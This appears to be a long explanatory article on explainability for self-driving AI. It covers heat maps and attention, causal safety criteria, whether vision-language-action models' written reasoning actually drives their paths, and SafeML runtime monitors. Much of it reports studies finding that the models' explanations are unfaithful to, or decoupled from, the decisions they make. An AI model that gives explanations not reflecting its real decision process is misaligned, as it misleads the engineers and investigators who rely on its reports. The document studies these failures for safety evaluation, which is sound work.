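
Some end-to-end networks also output the objects they have detected, or an occupancy map. An occupancy map is a grid of the road seen from above, in which each cell holds the probability that something is there now or will be in the next few seconds. An engineer can check whether the map shows a pedestrian in the right place and moving in the right direction.

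How much a predicted occupancy map explains depends on whether the network uses it to choose a path. Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving*, describe a planner that uses the map to score each possible path, so an error in the map can change the path. Other networks output the map separately, alongside the path. Kuznietsov and colleagues conclude that intermediate outputs give some insight into a network but can't directly explain its decisions and aren't guaranteed to be reliable.

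*Learning to Explain While Planning* (2026) trains a planner to output how much pressure each driving rule puts on the chosen path. At the crossing, the pressure from the collision rule should be high. The paper tests whether this pressure rises and falls with the danger of a collision in the next two seconds of the same simulated drive. A good match would mean that the output describes danger well, but it wouldn't prove that the rule had shaped the path.

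### Does attention show causes?

Kim and Canny tested their own attention maps by grouping the highlighted areas into blobs, blacking out one blob at a time and measuring whether the steering prediction got worse. In two sets of driving video, 62% and 58% of the blobs were spurious, meaning that hiding them had no real effect. One reason is that the network has to give weight to anything that might matter before identifying it. For example, it highlighted trees and bushes in places where road signs often stand. Kim and Canny therefore remove the spurious blobs before showing the map.

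The best-known criticism of attention as an explanation comes from research on text. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) compared attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance, its gradient and the change in output when they deleted it. Agreement between attention and gradients was about 0.37 for film reviews and only about 0.1 for a set of newsgroup posts, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. They could also usually find different attention weights that left the output unchanged. In one negative review, the network gave high weight to the word "waste", but moving that weight to "was" produced practically the same score.

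Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the comparison with other measures convincing but objected to the second experiment. Jain and Wallace had replaced the weights separately for each text without retraining the network that normally produces them. Finding another set of weights also shows merely that attention is not the only possible explanation. Wiegreffe and Pinter then gave every word equal weight and found that accuracy barely fell on some of the datasets (on news articles, the F1 score went from 0.964 to 0.960, where 1 is perfect). They concluded that these datasets can't be used to test attention, because the network doesn't need attention to perform well on them.

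In another test, they passed the attention weights to a simpler model that looks at each word separately. When this model predicted diabetes from hospital notes, weights from the original network gave an F1 score of 0.753, compared with 0.503 for weights from a network trained to have misleading attention and 0.404 for equal weights. So the original weights contained information about which words mattered, at least for that task.

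Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026) extended the dispute to driving in *Attention Is Not Relevance*. In more than 80,000 simulated scenes, they removed each object in turn and recorded how this changed the plan of PlanT 2.0, a newer version of the planner. They counted an object as relevant if removing it changed the planned speed by more than 2 m/s or moved the path by more than 1.5 metres on average. They chose these thresholds because listing the same objects in a different order could change the plan by nearly that much.

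They then tried three ways of combining the attention weights from the planner's eight layers. None found every relevant object, and settings that found more also flagged many objects that hardly mattered. Using only the last layer, a common choice, gave the worst results. Attention worked well on straight roads with one lane in each direction and less well on multi-lane roads and at intersections, where an engineer has the most objects to choose between.

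*PlanT* reported that attention could identify the most relevant object, even a distant one. As Lusvarghi and Gozalvez explain, the earlier test let a separate rule-based driver steer using only that object and measured how well it avoided collisions. This tests whether the object is dangerous, while the newer test checks whether it changed PlanT's own plan. But the newer test can miss relevant objects. If two pedestrians are crossing together, removing either one leaves the car braking for the other, so both count as irrelevant.

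### Heat maps from networks with random weights

Adebayo and colleagues proposed a simple check for heat maps. They replaced a trained image classifier's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, until nothing it had learned was left. A map that explains what the classifier learned should then change completely.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation and a version of Grad-CAM that uses it showed no change, even when all the weights were random. The result for integrated gradients was mixed. Positive and negative values in the map no longer matched the original, but a person could still make out the photographed bird in it after the researchers randomized several blocks of the network.

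In a second check, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training images. The network memorized more than 95% of the false labels but could only guess on new images. Guided backpropagation still highlighted sensible-looking parts of the handwritten digits. The maps that failed closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness and involves no training. This is worrying for the crossing, because the white stripes and the pedestrian's outline are full of sharp edges, so a map could highlight the pedestrian without depending on anything the network had learned about pedestrians.

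Later work narrowed this result. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the outcome depends on the task. Guided backpropagation passed the check when the images contained several objects and only one of them determined the correct answer. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that all the tested methods that leave the gradients unmodified are sensitive to the weights. An engineer should therefore repeat the check on the driving network rather than reject a method because it failed one check on different images.

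A map can also pass without highlighting what made the car brake, because passing shows only that the map depends on the network's weights. Hosseini Azad, Baradaran Shokouhi and colleagues (2026), who built a driving model that gives reasons for its decisions, go too far when they write that Grad-CAM passes published tests and "provides true interpretability".

### Explaining perception but not the plan

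Even a correct heat map for the pedestrian detector may not explain why the car braked. It shows which pixels led to the detection, but the planner may have braked because of the light instead. In the Tempe crash, a heat map of the car's detections would not have shown the rules that kept the car from braking.

Hosseini Azad and colleagues tried to connect decisions and reasons within one network. Their model takes a dashboard photograph and chooses from four actions, such as "stop", and 21 fixed reasons, such as "obstacle: pedestrian". It calculates the actions first, then feeds them into the part that selects the reasons. A Grad-CAM map accompanies the result.

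They trained and tested the model on photographs that people had labelled with actions and reasons. To measure whether it gets both right, they calculated a joint F1 score over the 33 valid pairs of action and reason. The model scored 48.7%, compared with 46.2% for an earlier model. An F1 score accounts for both missed and false pairs, so it isn't a share of cases, although they describe the result as making the correct decision for the correct reason in 48.73% of cases.

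A reason counts as "correct" here if it agrees with the human label, but the network could match the label without having used that reason. The model selects the reason after the action, so the reason it reports can't have caused the action, although both draw on the same image features. The F1 score for reasons rose from 0.542 with the network's own predicted actions to 0.607 when the researchers supplied the correct actions. This suggests that the model partly infers what reason a person would give for the action.

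The model would also identify the light more reliably than the pedestrian as a reason for "stop" at the crossing. Its F1 score was 0.795 for traffic lights and 0.509 for pedestrians. In one rainy scene, it correctly identified an obstacle on the left as a reason, and the heat map highlighted that obstacle, but the model still selected a left turn.

### What would count as safety evidence

A safety case for the crossing might claim that the car brakes for pedestrians whatever the traffic light shows. A single heat map, even a faithful one, can't support this claim because it covers only one moment, with the light showing one colour. In *Output Type Before Quality*, Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues (2026) ask the more basic question of whether a method returns the type of output that a safety standard requires.

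The 19 criteria for explanations are derived from ISO 26262, ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 and AMLAS, a guide to machine-learning safety from the University of York. They cover seven stages of a system's life. For identifying hazards, an explanation must trace the chain of cause and effect that leads to the dangerous behaviour, give the size of the effect, rule out other causes of the same pattern and list the conditions that trigger it. For investigating incidents, it must locate the fault, separate the root cause from its symptoms, show whether the trigger was already known and help update the safety case. A runtime monitor needs a signal that is fast enough, detects anomalies and updates continuously. The other eight criteria concern safety requirements, data, model development and verification.

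The researchers scored six methods by asking whether their type of output could meet each criterion, however well someone implemented it.

| Method | Satisfies | Partly satisfies | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural causal model | 16 | 3 | 0 |
| Causal tracing | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| Counterfactual explanation | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| SHAP | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| Written reasons from the driving model | 3 | 9 | 7 |
| Grad-CAM | 2 | 3 | 14 |

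A structural causal model is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, with rules for calculating what happens if someone changes one of them. SHAP fails many criteria because it produces a ranked list, which has no arrows. If SHAP ranks the brake lights of the car ahead above the pedestrian, the list doesn't show whether the lights influenced the network or whether the pedestrian made both cars slow down.

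To compare stages, the researchers gave two points for a satisfied criterion and one for a partly satisfied one. For hazard identification, the structural causal model got all 8 points, while counterfactual explanation, the best of the non-causal methods, got 3. That gap is 5/8, or about 62%, and the gap for both incident investigation and data management is 50%. The paper concludes that these three stages require causal methods because the gaps exceed its threshold of 30%. At the other four stages, other methods did at least as well as the two causal ones. SHAP is acceptable for safety requirements and verification, and Grad-CAM only for verification.

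These scores depend on how one reads the standards. The researchers use "causal" in the computer scientist Judea Pearl's strict sense, in which a cause is something that changes the result when deliberately altered. They acknowledge that other readings would favour causal methods less. The researchers, who all work for NVIDIA, also scored the methods themselves, but they plan to have outside raters repeat the scoring.

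A bigger problem is that a diagram with wrong arrows still gets a full score. This matters in the researchers' own trial, which added seven kinds of disturbance, such as fog, rain and brightness, to 1,996 real driving clips and ran a vision-language-action model on them. A simple comparison of clean and disturbed clips showed that all seven affected the path, but the fitted causal model connected only three of them to it, or four with a looser statistical threshold. The researchers correctly identified the disturbance from its later effects 30.4% of the time, slightly less than the 30.8% they would have achieved by always guessing the most common one.

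In one clip, which resembles the crossing, the car was slowly approaching a stop signal when added brightness pushed its planned path 32 metres off. SHAP ranked the brightness eighth, and the causal model's learned signal pointed to a symptom rather than the cause. In a larger set of failures that the written reasons had not reflected, SHAP ranked the true disturbance in its top five 52.9% of the time. Priyadershi and colleagues therefore accept that SHAP can help find possible causes, provided nobody presents its list as causal evidence.

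Kuznietsov and colleagues reached a compatible conclusion in 2024 after reviewing 84 papers. They found that heat maps, attention and Shapley values are neither consistent nor necessarily correct, so these methods are useful but not sufficient for regulators and courts. They recommend testing the methods more thoroughly and combining several, so that one may reveal what another does not. Under the rubric, combining SHAP with Grad-CAM would still not produce a chain of causes for hazard identification. According to the paper that presents the rubric, structural causal models appear nowhere in this review or in the 2021 survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous Driving*, so researchers have hardly tried the highest-scoring method in driving.

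The four-version experiment is probably the most convincing evidence available today for the claim about the crossing, if it is repeated over thousands of simulated crossings with the software version that will go on the road. It deliberately changes the suspected causes and measures how much the braking changes. It can't cover crossings that nobody thought to simulate.

Companies also have to decide in advance what an explanation should achieve, which seems difficult. Habiba, Mauser and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating RE Practices for Explainability*, asked eight practitioners at Daimler Truck to write and check explainability requirements for Active Side Guard Assist, a driver-assistance feature for trucks. The participants disagreed about what an explanation was, and then struggled to write testable requirements. The study is small and its results are preliminary, but a tester clearly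 could not pass or fail a requirement such as "the system shall explain its braking".

### Debugging by developers

These methods are more useful to developers because a heat map only has to suggest an idea that they can then test. If the idea is wrong, they lose an afternoon. For example, if the heat map for the crossing highlights the traffic light, a developer can turn the light green in simulation and see whether the car still brakes.

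Kuznietsov and colleagues describe several such uses. One team computed heat maps for a network that detects charging stations for buses, used them to find detections that relied on the wrong part of the image, and changed the training data to make the network more robust. Another removed points from laser scans to see which ones a 3D object detector depended on. A tool called Vatld helps developers examine how a traffic-light detector handles properties such as colour, background and rotation. The choice of method still matters. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) points out that a map that looks the same for trained and random weights can't help anyone debug the model.

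Attribution can also help developers choose which clips to review. Yang and colleagues summarized each map by how concentrated it was, how far it spread within each camera image and how unevenly it covered the six cameras. They used these three numbers to predict whether the planned path would hit something in the recorded scene. Given one colliding path and one safe path, the prediction ranked the colliding one as riskier 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It did equally well on held-out scenes. Predictions based on the number and layout of objects in the scene achieved only 55% to 64%, so the maps added information about the planner itself. This is accurate enough to sort clips for review, but it would make a poor alarm in a moving car, partly because good braking at a crossing might also produce a map concentrated on one pedestrian.

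A driver can't investigate a false lead in the two seconds before the crossing. Kuznietsov and colleagues also found no user studies among the papers on heat maps, attention and intermediate outputs, so those papers provide no evidence that such pictures help the people in the car. A court has plenty of time, but it needs to know what caused one particular crash. An expert witness who has the car's records and software version could rerun the software on the images with the pedestrian removed.

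## Explanations that driving models write in words

A vision-language-action (VLA) model writes an explanation as part of planning a path, whereas engineers have to compute a heat map separately. At a zebra crossing with a red light, it might write "Slow down because a pedestrian is entering the crossing" and then output a path that slows down. This explanation is faithful only if it reflects what produced the decision. If the model responded only to the red light, the explanation is unfaithful, even though it sounds right.

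### Where the sentences come from

Early work mostly captioned driving. The 2018 dataset BDD-X contains a small number of explanations that people wrote for drivers' behaviour, and later projects used language models to write many more. According to the survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), such text showed that language models could reason about driving scenes, but it often didn't lead to anything a car could execute. NVIDIA's developers also found much of it too vague to train on. Some captions only advised caution or mentioned sunny weather, and others cited events that had not happened yet, because the labeller had seen the whole video.

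NVIDIA labelled the driving videos for *Alpamayo-R1* in two steps. Annotators first watch the two seconds before a decision and mark anything that might matter, such as a pedestrian. They then watch the next six seconds, choose the driver's decision from a fixed list and write an explanation that uses only causes they have already marked. People checked or wrote roughly a tenth of the labels, and models such as GPT-5 produced the rest. The dataset has 700,000 video segments.

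*AutoVLA* (Zhou, Cai and colleagues, 2025) used a larger model to write the explanations and gave it the driver's real action as a hint. Annotators judged 88.8% of 3,000 samples correct.

Neither procedure includes asking the driver why they acted. If the driver at the crossing slowed down for the light and the label gives the pedestrian as the reason, nobody will notice, because both explanations fit the video. The model therefore learns to write the explanations a sensible observer would give for someone else's driving.

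### From a scene to a sentence and a path

Alpamayo-R1 generates its explanation one token at a time. Generating about 40 tokens takes 70 of the 99 milliseconds the whole process needs. A smaller network then starts with random values for acceleration and curvature and refines them in a few steps until they describe a drivable path. During these steps, it has access to what the language model computed from the images, the car's recent motion and the explanation.

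AutoVLA uses a single network to write its reasoning and plan the car's path. After the text, it builds a five-second path by choosing ten action tokens from a codebook of 2,048 half-second movements. It can also write a stock phrase in place of the reasoning. Runs with the stock phrase took 1.1 seconds on average, compared with 10.5 seconds with reasoning, so the developers penalized long reasoning during training to discourage it in simple scenes.

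Both models can be described with two probabilities:

c ~ p(c | x)

a ~ p(a | c, x)

Here x is the scene, meaning the camera images, the car's recent motion and any navigation instructions. The model samples the reasoning c from a probability distribution over texts given x, then samples the path a from a distribution that may depend on both c and x.

Because the formula for the path also includes the scene, the network can plan from the images and the car's motion alone, in which case p(a | c, x) = p(a | x). For example, the probability of braking at the crossing might be 0.95 both after a sentence about the pedestrian and after "the road is clear". The model still satisfies both formulas, but the sentence has no influence on the braking.

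Training doesn't prevent this, because developers adjust the network until it gives a high probability to the recorded explanation and the recorded path, and it may be able to predict the path well without using the explanation. They could force the path to depend on the text by removing x from the second formula, but a sentence can't contain the exact position of every kerb and car. Removing x would also be dangerous, since one wrong sentence could make the car drive at a pedestrian who is in the cameras' view.

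Some newer designs further weaken the connection between explanation and action. *AUGUstus* (2026) describes a model that outputs the path before the text so that it can react quickly, so the text can't have caused that path. *TacitVLA* (2026) describes a robot model in which the part that chooses actions never reads the reasoning written for the current step. The robot succeeds as often as a version that does read it. In two comparisons with a version trained without reasoning, it succeeds 3.5% and 5.3% more often. Learning to write explanations can therefore improve a network even if it doesn't use them to act.

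### Editing the reasoning

The direct way to test whether the text affects the path is to change the text and keep the scene the same. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues at the South Korean university KAIST did this in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (October 2026). They tested five kinds of edits on AutoVLA, Alpamayo-R1, the later Alpamayo-1.5 and ORION. ORION's planner receives an internal summary from the language model instead of the written text.

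| Edit | What the researchers did | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Filler | Replaced the text with meaningless tokens of the same length | A row of dots |
| Mistake | Had a language model rewrite the decision | "Nudge left" becomes "nudge right", with a matching reason |
| Negation | Used a fixed template to reverse the decision | "Stop for the pedestrian" becomes "no need to stop" |
| Swap | Inserted a decision from another scene | "Slow down for speed bumps" becomes "accelerate to follow the car ahead" |
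| Deletion | Removed the text | An empty string |

A path might also change because the wording is unfamiliar. The researchers therefore had a language model paraphrase each explanation without changing its meaning, and subtracted the effect of the paraphrase:

Δ = D(a_edited, a_original) − D(a_paraphrased, a_original)

D is the average distance between corresponding points on two paths. If an edit moves the path by 0.8 metres and the paraphrase moves it by 0.3 metres, Δ is the difference, 0.5 metres. To judge whether that is large, the researchers also measured how far the path moved when they blanked the cameras.

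They used 799 scenes from the DriveLM dataset and 349 from NVIDIA's PhysicalAI-AV, and ran each test with three random seeds. The table gives the average effect in metres. The camera column shows the full change, without subtracting the effect of a paraphrase.

| Model and dataset | Deletion | Filler | Swap | Mistake | Negation | Blank cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.450 | 0.393 | 0.012 | 0.196 | 0.016 | 2.37 |
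| ORION, DriveLM | 0.178 | 0.194 | 0.022 | −0.018 | 0.107 | 2.41 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.667 | 0.440 | 0.112 | 0.261 | 0.037 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.219 | 0.027 | 0.070 | 0.483 | 0.101 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.005 | 0.098 | 0.475 | 0.639 | 0.600 | 3.28 |

AutoVLA and ORION need some normal text where the explanation goes, but what the text says matters much less than its presence. On PhysicalAI-AV, deleting AutoVLA's reasoning moved the path 26% as much as blanking the cameras did, while using a template to reverse the decision moved it only about 1% as much. For ORION, an edit that introduced a mistake had slightly less effect than a harmless paraphrase.

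Alpamayo-1.5 responds to the meaning of its written reasoning. The three edits that changed its decision moved the path 14% to 19% as much as blanking the cameras did, while deletion had almost no effect. The tested version of Alpamayo-R1 responded clearly only to the mistake edit. Unlike Alpamayo-1.5, that version was trained without reinforcement learning, which may explain the difference.

These percentages are hard to interpret as a measure of safety. Blanking the cameras is an extreme disturbance, and an average can hide a few scenes where the text has a large effect. A small effect can also be desirable. If someone replaces "stop for the pedestrian" with "no need to stop", the car should still stop, because the pedestrian is visible. But a car that safely ignores a false sentence may also ignore a true one, so an investigator can't learn much from its sentences about why it acted.

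In tests that masked parts of Alpamayo-1.5's input, *CausalDriveBench* (2026) found no measurable influence of the model's reasoning on its path in any configuration. Part of the disagreement with Manalu and colleagues may come from the method, since they also found almost no effect when they deleted this model's text, and larger effects when they contradicted it.

### Does the text describe the path?

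A model's text might describe its path accurately even if it doesn't cause the path. Manalu and colleagues selected scenes in which a model had written that it would go left or right, and checked whether its path ended on that side of the car. AutoVLA's path did in 187 of 202 DriveLM scenes and 66 of 74 PhysicalAI-AV scenes. Alpamayo-R1's did in 59 of 121 scenes and Alpamayo-1.5's in 71 of 155, both no better than chance.

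This may make the Alpamayo models look worse than they are. Their explanations often mention a small nudge within the lane, and a car that nudges left on a right-hand bend still ends up to the right of where it was first pointing. Foutter and colleagues, whose work on faithfulness is discussed below, tell their annotators not to treat sideways displacement on a curve as evidence of a manoeuvre. A fairer test would measure the nudge relative to the lane.

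The KAIST researchers then used image-editing software to remove an object that a model had named as a reason, such as a stopped truck, along with its shadow and reflections. They prepared 157 such cases for Alpamayo-1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA. After checking the edits by hand, they had each model write a new explanation and plan a new path.

The new explanations no longer mentioned the missing object as present or relevant, which shows that the text responds to the camera images. But the path did not always match the new text. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5 had written that it would nudge right because of a truck. With the truck gone, it wrote that it would nudge left because of another vehicle, but the path stayed about the same. The findings include examples of such mismatches but do not report how often they occur.

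### The Reasoning-Planning Decoupling Hypothesis

In *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025), Song, Huai and colleagues proposed a general explanation for these mismatches. According to their Reasoning-Planning Decoupling Hypothesis, current training produces models that plan mainly from shortcuts, such as the car's speed and recent positions, and write reasoning as a by-product.

Researchers built a dataset of about 50,000 driving samples in which they could remove each type of information separately, then trained several versions of the same model. On a three-second planning test scored out of 100, the version with images, reasoning and text describing the car's motion and route scored 92.56. A version without reasoning scored 92.58, and one with neither reasoning nor images scored 92.92. Removing only the text about motion and route lowered the score to 54.56.

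The researchers also replaced the decision in a trained model's reasoning with an incompatible decision from another scene. The score hardly changed, at 92.39. In another test, they mirrored the car's recorded history so that a drift to the left became a drift to the right. The planned manoeuvre switched sides too, but in every sample they inspected, the written reasoning still supported the original direction.

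The blind model's high score is also a reason for caution. If a car can score 92.92 without seeing the road, the test mostly rewards keeping the same speed and direction for three seconds, so reasoning would have little chance to help. Manalu and colleagues object that comparing separately trained models doesn't show whether a particular model uses its text, although the test with the swapped decision addresses this.

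The hypothesis therefore fits AutoVLA and ORION fairly well and Alpamayo-1.5 less well, since contradictory text clearly changed that model's path. It is probably better to measure decoupling in each model than to assume that every VLA has it.

### Functional and faithful reasoning

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, July 2026), from Stanford, NVIDIA and other institutions, distinguishes two qualities of reasoning that developers often combine. Reasoning is functional if it improves driving and faithful if it reflects the process that chose the action. *TacitVLA* shows with a robot that training on reasoning can be useful even when the action doesn't depend on the text.

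The researchers first compared Alpamayo's output before and after reinforcement learning on 200 samples. An annotator judged whether the two explanations differed meaningfully and whether each matched the scene, and the researchers recorded which version planned the more accurate path. Sideways accuracy improved most reliably when the explanation had also improved, but paths often got better even when the explanation was no better or had become worse. The researchers acknowledge that the result is inconclusive, and some of the groups they compared were small.

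They then defined a strict standard. The model would describe the scene, justify a manoeuvre from that description, choose a labelled action such as "yield" from the justification, and compute the path from that action. Each step would depend only on the previous one. If someone changed "keep lane" to "turn right", the path would have to turn right. This is difficult to verify during training, so they check five pairs for consistency instead:

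- the image and the scene description
- the scene description and the justification
- the justification and the labelled action
- the labelled action and the path
- the justification and the path

Assuming a perfect judge, a model that fails any of the five checks doesn't meet the strict standard, but a model can pass all five without meeting it. At the zebra crossing, the network might brake only because of the red light and write that it is slowing for the pedestrian. The pedestrian is there, slowing down is a sensible response, and the path does slow down, so the explanation passes every check. It is still unfaithful, because the car would have braked the same way without the pedestrian.

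To use these checks in training, the researchers built Pinocchio, a critic that estimates whether each pair is consistent. They trained it on 40,000 examples labeled by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. On a sample of about 90 usable cases per check, Gemini's labels matched the majority of four human annotators 87% to 95% of the time. Pinocchio's balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to consistent and inconsistent cases, was 87% on held-out examples.

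The researchers then rewarded a driving model both for accurate paths and for explanations that Pinocchio rated as consistent. In about 20,000 German scenes, 61.4% of its outputs passed all the checks, compared with 57.5% for a model rewarded by another AI judge, similar to NVIDIA's approach, and 43.4% for one rewarded only for accurate paths. The reported gains of 4% and 18% are differences in percentage points. The Pinocchio-rewarded model's path error was 4.32 metres, slightly higher than the 4.17 metres of the model rewarded only for accuracy. It also described scenes less accurately than the model rewarded by the other judge. Its advantage came from the two checks that compare text with the path.

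Another reported gain, a factor of 1.6, is much less certain. The researchers used Gemini to add hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 scenes. The Pinocchio-trained model recognized the hazard and responded accordingly in 7.6% of cases, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo-1.5, or about five scenes against three. Gemini also labelled Pinocchio's training data and graded the results, so any systematic errors it makes could affect the whole experiment.

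NVIDIA had already used a simpler consistency reward for *Alpamayo-R1*. A program compared the manoeuvre described in the text with the planned acceleration and steering, and gave one point if they matched. In a small version of the model, the consistency score rose from 0.62 to 0.85. When the developers rewarded only the quality of the reasoning, the grade for the text rose from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5, but consistency fell to 0.53. Someone who read only the explanations would have missed this drop and thought the model was becoming more trustworthy.

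### Fog and sensor noise

An explanation is most useful when something is going wrong, such as when fog hides the car ahead. In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) added fog, noise and brightness changes to 1,996 driving clips and compared Alpamayo-R1's output on the altered and clean versions.

The path changed by 4.1 metres on average when the explanation stayed exactly the same, and by 21.8 metres when the explanation changed. These figures combine the differences at all 64 points of the path and correspond to roughly 0.5 and 2.7 metres per point. Of the changed explanations, 98.9% contained a different action or object. In one case, the model stopped mentioning the vehicle ahead and wrote that nothing needed attention.

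A changed explanation could therefore serve as a warning. When the researchers treated it as an alarm for path changes of more than 5 metres by the same combined measure, 83% of alarms were correct, and the alarms caught 65% of the large changes. In heavy noise, false alarms rose to 27% of the cases without a large change. The researchers had a clean copy of every image for comparison, which a car in real fog would not have. They suggest comparing explanations from one moment to the next, but have not tested this.

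The link between text and path here is also only a correlation. Fog can disturb the image features that both depend on, so the two can change together even if the text has no influence on the path. Readers also can't tell from the explanation that the images are damaged, because the model wrote that the lane ahead was clear with essentially the same confidence whether the images were clean or damaged.

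### The developers' case for written reasoning

Developers have good reason to keep the text even if it is not fully faithful, because generating it can improve driving. In NVIDIA's difficult test scenes, adding reasoning reduced the error of the best of six candidate paths from 0.994 to 0.868 metres. In 75 simulated scenarios, the car left the drivable area in 11% of runs with reasoning and 17% without it. Close encounters with other road users fell from 4% to 3%, but this difference is well within the margin of error.

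Priyadershi and Frtunikj also found that Alpamayo-R1's average path error was 11.8% lower when it could write its reasoning than when they cut it off after one token. They caution that the cutoff changes the amount of text as well as its content, so extra computation could account for part of the benefit. With AutoVLA, reasoning didn't help on the nuPlan dataset until the model was trained on more than about 50,000 samples.

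Written reasoning might also let a model correct itself. *Counterfactual VLA* describes a model that writes down its intended actions, considers what could happen if it took them, and revises them before driving. However, *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) found that such counterfactual reasoning consistently made decisions more cautious while the explanations became more varied. A model that had only learned to be cautious after writing about danger would behave the same way, and could brake unnecessarily.

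Engineers can still conveniently search thousands of drives using readable text. For example, a search for "road ahead is clear" in clips where the car later braked hard could find useful failures, which the engineer can check against the video.

### What an investigator can infer from a logged sentence

Suppose the car hits the pedestrian at the crossing, and its log contains the sentence "Keep lane because the road ahead is clear". The investigator can conclude that this software version wrote that sentence at that moment. If the video clearly shows the pedestrian, the sentence was wrong, and the investigator has good reason to examine how the model handled the images. If the model had written "slow down" but planned to speed up, the investigator could also identify that fault without knowing how the network works internally.

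The network may have detected the pedestrian even though the sentence doesn't mention them. The part that planned the path had its own access to the image features, and may have responded to the pedestrian too weakly or too late. If the sentence had mentioned the pedestrian, the car could still have been slowing for the light rather than for them.

An investigator who reruns the software with the pedestrian removed from the images should also rerun it with the original images and only the model's written explanation replaced. If the path changes only in the first run, the explanation probably had little influence on it. The log should also record whether the model wrote the explanation before or after planning the path, and the random seed, because the same images can produce a different explanation on another run.

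## Comparing live camera data with training data

A driving model can describe the lane ahead as clear just as confidently in fog as in sunshine, so its explanations may not reveal that a camera image is bad. A runtime monitor is a separate component that watches the model as it runs and raises an alarm when the model's output may be untrustworthy. Some monitors check whether live camera images resemble the training images, regardless of the model's explanations or decisions.

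SafeML is a family of such monitors. Aslansefat, Sorokos and colleagues proposed it in *SafeML* (2020) and tested it on artificial data and records of network attacks. In 2021 Aslansefat and colleagues adapted it to camera images as SafeML II. This version compares a batch of live images with stored statistics of the training images by calculating a statistical distance, a number that measures how different the two sets are. If the distance is too large, the car prompts a human to decide what to do. According to *Q-SafeML* (2025), SafeML is one of the few techniques that the German specification DIN SPEC 92005 cites for measuring the uncertainty of machine learning.

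### Measuring the distance between two sets of values

Suppose the software reads one pixel near the middle of a speed-limit sign. The pixel's brightness can range from 0 (black) to 255 (white). In four training images the brightness is 100, 110, 120 and 130, and in four live images it is 60, 70, 110 and 120.

The empirical cumulative distribution function (ECDF) gives the share of values that are no greater than x:

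F(x) = (number of values ≤ x) / (total number of values)

The table compares the ECDF of the training values, F, with that of the live values, G.

| Brightness x | F(x), training | G(x), live | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 110 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 120 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 130 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance is the largest gap between the two functions:

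D = max |F(x) − G(x)|

Here it is 0.5, because half of the live values are 70 or darker and none of the training values are. The Wasserstein distance is the whole area between the two functions:

W = ∫ |F(x) − G(x)| dx

Each gap extends to the next brightness in the table, so the area is 0.25 × 10 + 0.5 × 30 + 0.25 × 10 + 0.25 × 10 + 0.25 × 10 = 25. Sorting both sets and pairing their values in order gives differences of 40, 40, 10 and 10, which also average 25.

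The two distances respond to different changes. If the two darkest live values were 0 and 10 instead of 60 and 70, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance would still be 0.5, but the Wasserstein distance would rise to 55.

SafeML II can also use three other distances. Kuiper's distance is the sum of the largest gap in each direction, and Cramér-von Mises adds up squared gaps, as *Power Studies For Two-Sample and Goodness-of-Fit Methods For Multivariate Data* (2026) describes. Anderson-Darling also adds up squared gaps but gives more weight to differences among the darkest and brightest values.

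A distance can be large by chance, especially with few images. SafeML II therefore calculates a p-value by bootstrapping, which means drawing new samples at random from the existing data. In a simple version, the software mixes the training and live values, then repeatedly draws two new groups and measures the distance between them. The p-value is the share of these distances that are at least as large as the one between the original training and live values.

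In the example, randomly dividing the eight values into two groups of four gives a Wasserstein distance of 25 or more whenever 60 and 70 land in the same group. This happens 43% of the time, so the p-value is 0.43 and the difference could easily be due to chance. A small p-value would suggest that the live images really differ from the training images, but it would not give the probability that the car has misread the sign.

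### From stored statistics to a request for help

SafeML II has an offline phase, before the car drives, and an online phase on the road. In the offline phase, engineers collect a trusted set of labelled images and train a classifier, a network that assigns each image to a class such as "60 km/h". Aslansefat and colleagues assume that the images cover most situations, all the labels are correct and the classes are similar in size. If the classifier is accurate enough, for example above 95%, the software stores the empirical cumulative distribution function (ECDF), mean and variance of every pixel for each class.

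The online phase works as follows:

1. A buffer collects a batch of live images. Nobody has labelled them.
2. The classifier labels each image itself.
3. The software calculates the ECDFs of the live images in each class and measures their distance from the stored ones.
4. It calculates a p-value for each distance and discards distances with a p-value of 0.05 or more.
5. It derives a confidence level from the remaining distances and compares it with a threshold that a safety expert has chosen in advance.

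If the confidence is above the threshold, the car accepts the classifier's answer and stores a report. If it is slightly below, the car gathers more data, possibly from GPS, a stored map or nearby vehicles. If it is far below, the car asks the driver to decide. For cars without a steering wheel, the researchers suggest that someone in a control centre drive the car remotely.

The method works with any classifier because it needs only the images and the classifier's outputs. But the researchers give no formula for turning the distances into a confidence level. They also leave experts to choose the threshold and the buffer size, although both affect how often the alarm is right.

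The second step may not expose the mistake if the classifier reads the foggy 60 km/h sign as 80. The software groups the image with other signs classified as 80 and compares it with training images of 80 signs. This comparison could reveal the error, but both signs have a red ring, a white background and a zero in the same place, so only the pixels around one digit differ much.

### The traffic-sign experiment

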